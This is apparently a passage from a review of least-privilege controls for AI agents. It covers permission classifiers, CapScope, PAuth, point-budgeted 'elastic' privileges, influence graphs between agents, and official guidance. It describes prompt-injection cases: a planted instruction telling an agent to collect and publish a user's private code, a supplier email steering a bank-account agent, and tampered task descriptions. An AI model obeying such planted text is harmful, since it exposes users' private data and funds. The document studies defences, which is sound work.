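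The 84.4% doesn't measure a reduction in successful attacks, because all the tasks were harmless. It also counts removing permissions the agent needed as an improvement, and 23% of the tasks lost at least one of these. An agent without a necessary permission has to ask for it or give up.

Noyan's classifier made fewer of these wrongful refusals when it was set to grant permissions on weaker evidence, but it also granted more unnecessary permissions. The recommended setting requires more confidence for riskier permissions. The table compares the classifier, a small model based on RoBERTa-large, with Claude Haiku 4.5, before the departmental limits apply.

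| Classifier | Setting | Tasks that lost a needed permission | Average surplus, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Strictest | 27% | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa-large | Recommended | 21% | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa-large | Loosest | 16% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Strictest | 22% | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Recommended | 14% | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Loosest | 10% | 2.88 |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should wrongly restrict fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, which roughly means that at least nine in ten granted permissions are necessary. No setting met both conditions. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate of wrongly restricted tasks, measured at 21%, could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%, but even 14% is above the 10% limit.

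The forbidden combinations made no difference when the classifier worked. Without it, they reduced three departments' permissions by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6%, 22% and 31% of those departments' tasks. One rule kept agents from having access to both uploaded files and the web. Every department could read uploaded files, so the rule also removed web access from tasks that involved no uploads. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when an agent has already used the first. This should have allowed 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, but he hasn't tested it.

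He didn't measure delay either. He expects, based on published figures for similar models, that RoBERTa-large would take tens to hundreds of milliseconds and Haiku up to a second.

Noyan argues that finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier. Permission to read the company's database accounted for 34% of the remaining risk-weighted surplus. This single permission covered both harmless and confidential records, so the classifier could not grant access to one without the other.

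### When the limits are set

Progent lets the policy grow during a task, while CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String*, sets an upper limit on access before a coding agent reads any file. A model receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will require. A conventional program checks this prediction and sets the limit. Text that an agent reads later can't raise the limit, though the user can approve an exception.

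When one agent passes work to another, CapScope gives the second agent only the permissions within this limit that its part of the work needs. This separation is the main reason CapScope stopped most of the attacks that succeeded when the agents shared one list of permissions. Permitted commands can still be unsafe. For example, running a project's tests runs the project's code, which could be malicious, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

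*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which treats the user's request as the authorisation. If a user asks an agent to pay Bob $20, PAuth authorises that payment, whereas an OAuth scope might authorise payments in general. PAuth's authorisation ends with the task. AgenTRIM, another system that Surapani and colleagues review, filters the agent's tools again at each step.

*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over a permission's whole life, which includes ending the permission on time. For example, a MiniScope user who always allows the agent to send email may approve of every message it sends this month. The agent still has that permission on days when it has nothing to send, and a malicious message could exploit it then.

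### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", which charges an agent for every minute it holds extra authority. They report no experimental results, and the figures below come from a simulation they made to illustrate the proposal.

The agent always has a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, the most permissions the agent can have without further approval. Within the envelope, the agent borrows permissions for a limited time, such as an hour for reading or 20 minutes for writing. Borrowing uses up a budget of points that refills slowly. If the budget runs out, the issuer (the program that grants the permissions) withdraws all permissions above the baseline. The agent can see how many points each permission uses and can return one early to save points.

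More powerful permissions cost more. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The issuer adds the weights of the borrowed permissions and multiplies the total by

s = 1/(1 − φ),

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent has already held during the session, including what it would gain from the new request. If there are several forbidden combinations, the largest share counts. In the example, the forbidden combination consists of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, private data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally.

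With one of the three properties, φ is 1/3, so s = 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and s is 3. With all three, φ would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero. The issuer refuses such a request no matter how many points remain.

Suppose an agent has to repair a public project. It has read issues written by strangers, so it already has one property. The charge for borrowing permission to read the code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 points a minute. Permission to write to the project adds a second property, so the charge for both permissions together is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 points a minute. In the simulation, the agent reads the code for six minutes, then writes for six minutes and returns both permissions. The total is 93 points, including a small surcharge for making a second request. If the agent had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes from the start, the total would have been 240 points.

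In a second example, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private project a minute, and the surcharge for repeated requests raises the total charge from 3.5 to 49.3 points a minute. After eight projects, it doesn't have enough points for a ninth, and its budget of 600 points runs out about ten minutes later. The issuer also refuses the agent's attempts to publish the code, since publishing would complete the forbidden combination.

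The budget did not stop the agent from reading eight private projects, which it could have copied in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but not the harm it does with that authority. They would forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one. An attacker could also interrupt honest work by making the agent waste its budget. Some legitimate tasks, such as moving private code to a public project, would need an exception.

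Nobody has tested whether agents would try to save points. The experiments with privilege labels suggest that information about power influences a model's choices, but those labels weren't tied to a budget. If agents ignored the point values, the issuer would still enforce the limits, but tasks might stop more often because the points ran out.

### Ambiguous and manipulated tasks

All these methods depend on knowing what the task needs, and users often don't say. "Tidy up my inbox" might mean archiving messages or deleting them. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models, asked to infer permissions, left out some that the task needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. A stricter model would grant fewer unused or sensitive permissions but leave out more of the needed ones.

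The usual response is to start with the narrower reading of the task and let the agent request more access. The user can then answer a specific question, such as whether the agent may delete 300 messages, more easily than a general request for access. But each question adds an approval prompt, and people pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

An attacker may also influence the task's description. Users sometimes paste a web page into a request or, as in Progent's example, tell the agent to do whatever an email says. Noyan warns that a classifier will grant too much access if someone has tampered with the description. CapScope reduces this risk by ignoring the contents of files when it sets the limit, but its developers did not test it against malicious instructions hidden in file names.

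Access limits that don't depend on the task description, such as a department's limits, offer some protection because they apply however an attacker words the task. But a department's limits allow much more access than a single task requires, so they work better as a backstop than as the main control.

A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions, since two sets can each be enough without either including the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's paper does not discuss whether its answer is unique. MiniScope chooses between such sets automatically by counting methods, and an owner with different priorities would need to change how it scores them.

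### Harmless permissions that combine

Limits set for each agent separately may not account for what several agents can do together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, considers least privilege insufficient for this reason. In Alhindi's experiment, for example, a note in a supplier's email reached the agent that could change bank accounts.

Parisel proposes drawing a graph of which agents can influence which others. One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. An agent's effective autonomy then includes its own permissions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

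A large company might end up with a graph in which nearly every agent is connected, so Parisel keeps only the links that span distant or sensitive parts of the organisation. For two actions on different resources, the distance is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. If only the company as a whole contains both, D is 0 and d is at least 0.5. If they belong to the same division, one level down, D is 1 and d is at most 0.25. A company that sets its threshold at 0.5 would therefore examine links between finance and engineering but not those within finance.

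Some agents can also grant access that they don't have themselves. An agent that approves access requests may be unable to open the payroll, but a manipulated message could persuade it to give someone else access. A review that lists only what each agent can read or change would miss this risk.

Parisel offers the theory for companies to use alongside least privilege when they design their systems. The theory identifies possible routes of influence but doesn't show that an attack would succeed along any of them. It also treats every channel between two agents as two-way, so it will flag some harmless arrangements. A company can respond by giving each agent separate permissions, as CapScope does, and by treating the right to approve access as an administrator's permission. The ceiling in Parkinson and colleagues' example forbids all administrative changes.

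### Official and expert guidance

In May 2026, Singapore brought together AI developers, government safety institutes, academics and civil society groups to agree on priorities for AI safety. The resulting consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its companion guidance on agents lists ten principles, starting with least privilege. Under this principle, an agent should have only the capabilities its current task needs, those capabilities should change as the task changes, and any increase should require explicit authorisation.

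Under the guidance, agent developers should tie permissions to the current task rather than to the agent's lasting identity, and check access before each tool runs. Organisations that deploy agents should decide which actions need fresh authorisation. Cloud companies should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

Governments give similar advice. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent and to enforce the limits through authentication and authorisation. Singapore's cybersecurity agency wants privileges tailored to each agent within a system. China's industry ministry recommends least privilege and says agents should not use administrator privileges. Taken literally, the advice against administrator privileges would rule out some useful work, such as locking employees' stolen accounts at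 night, unless a service offers that permission separately.

These documents make unenforceable recommendations that go beyond what the tested methods can reliably deliver. Noyan's system came closest to setting permissions for each task in advance, but it did not meet his own standard. Progent did better at preserving task completion, but its benchmarks used a limited set of tools, and every expansion of permissions was approved automatically.

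### What developers do in practice

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that organisations are deploying agents faster than they are adapting their identity and authorisation systems. Microsoft sells such systems, but other evidence supports this warning. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agents, nine of 35 participants had controlled both the data and the tools available to their agents. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for the industry, and some participants may have used controls they didn't mention.

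In late 2025, Zhu and colleagues compared what ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors to outside services could do with the permissions they requested, and found that six requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only features for reading messages, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete them. Those permissions covered 50 methods, while MiniScope found a set that covered 32. Claude's connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar requested nothing extra, so a widely used product can request only the permissions it needs without losing the features it advertises.
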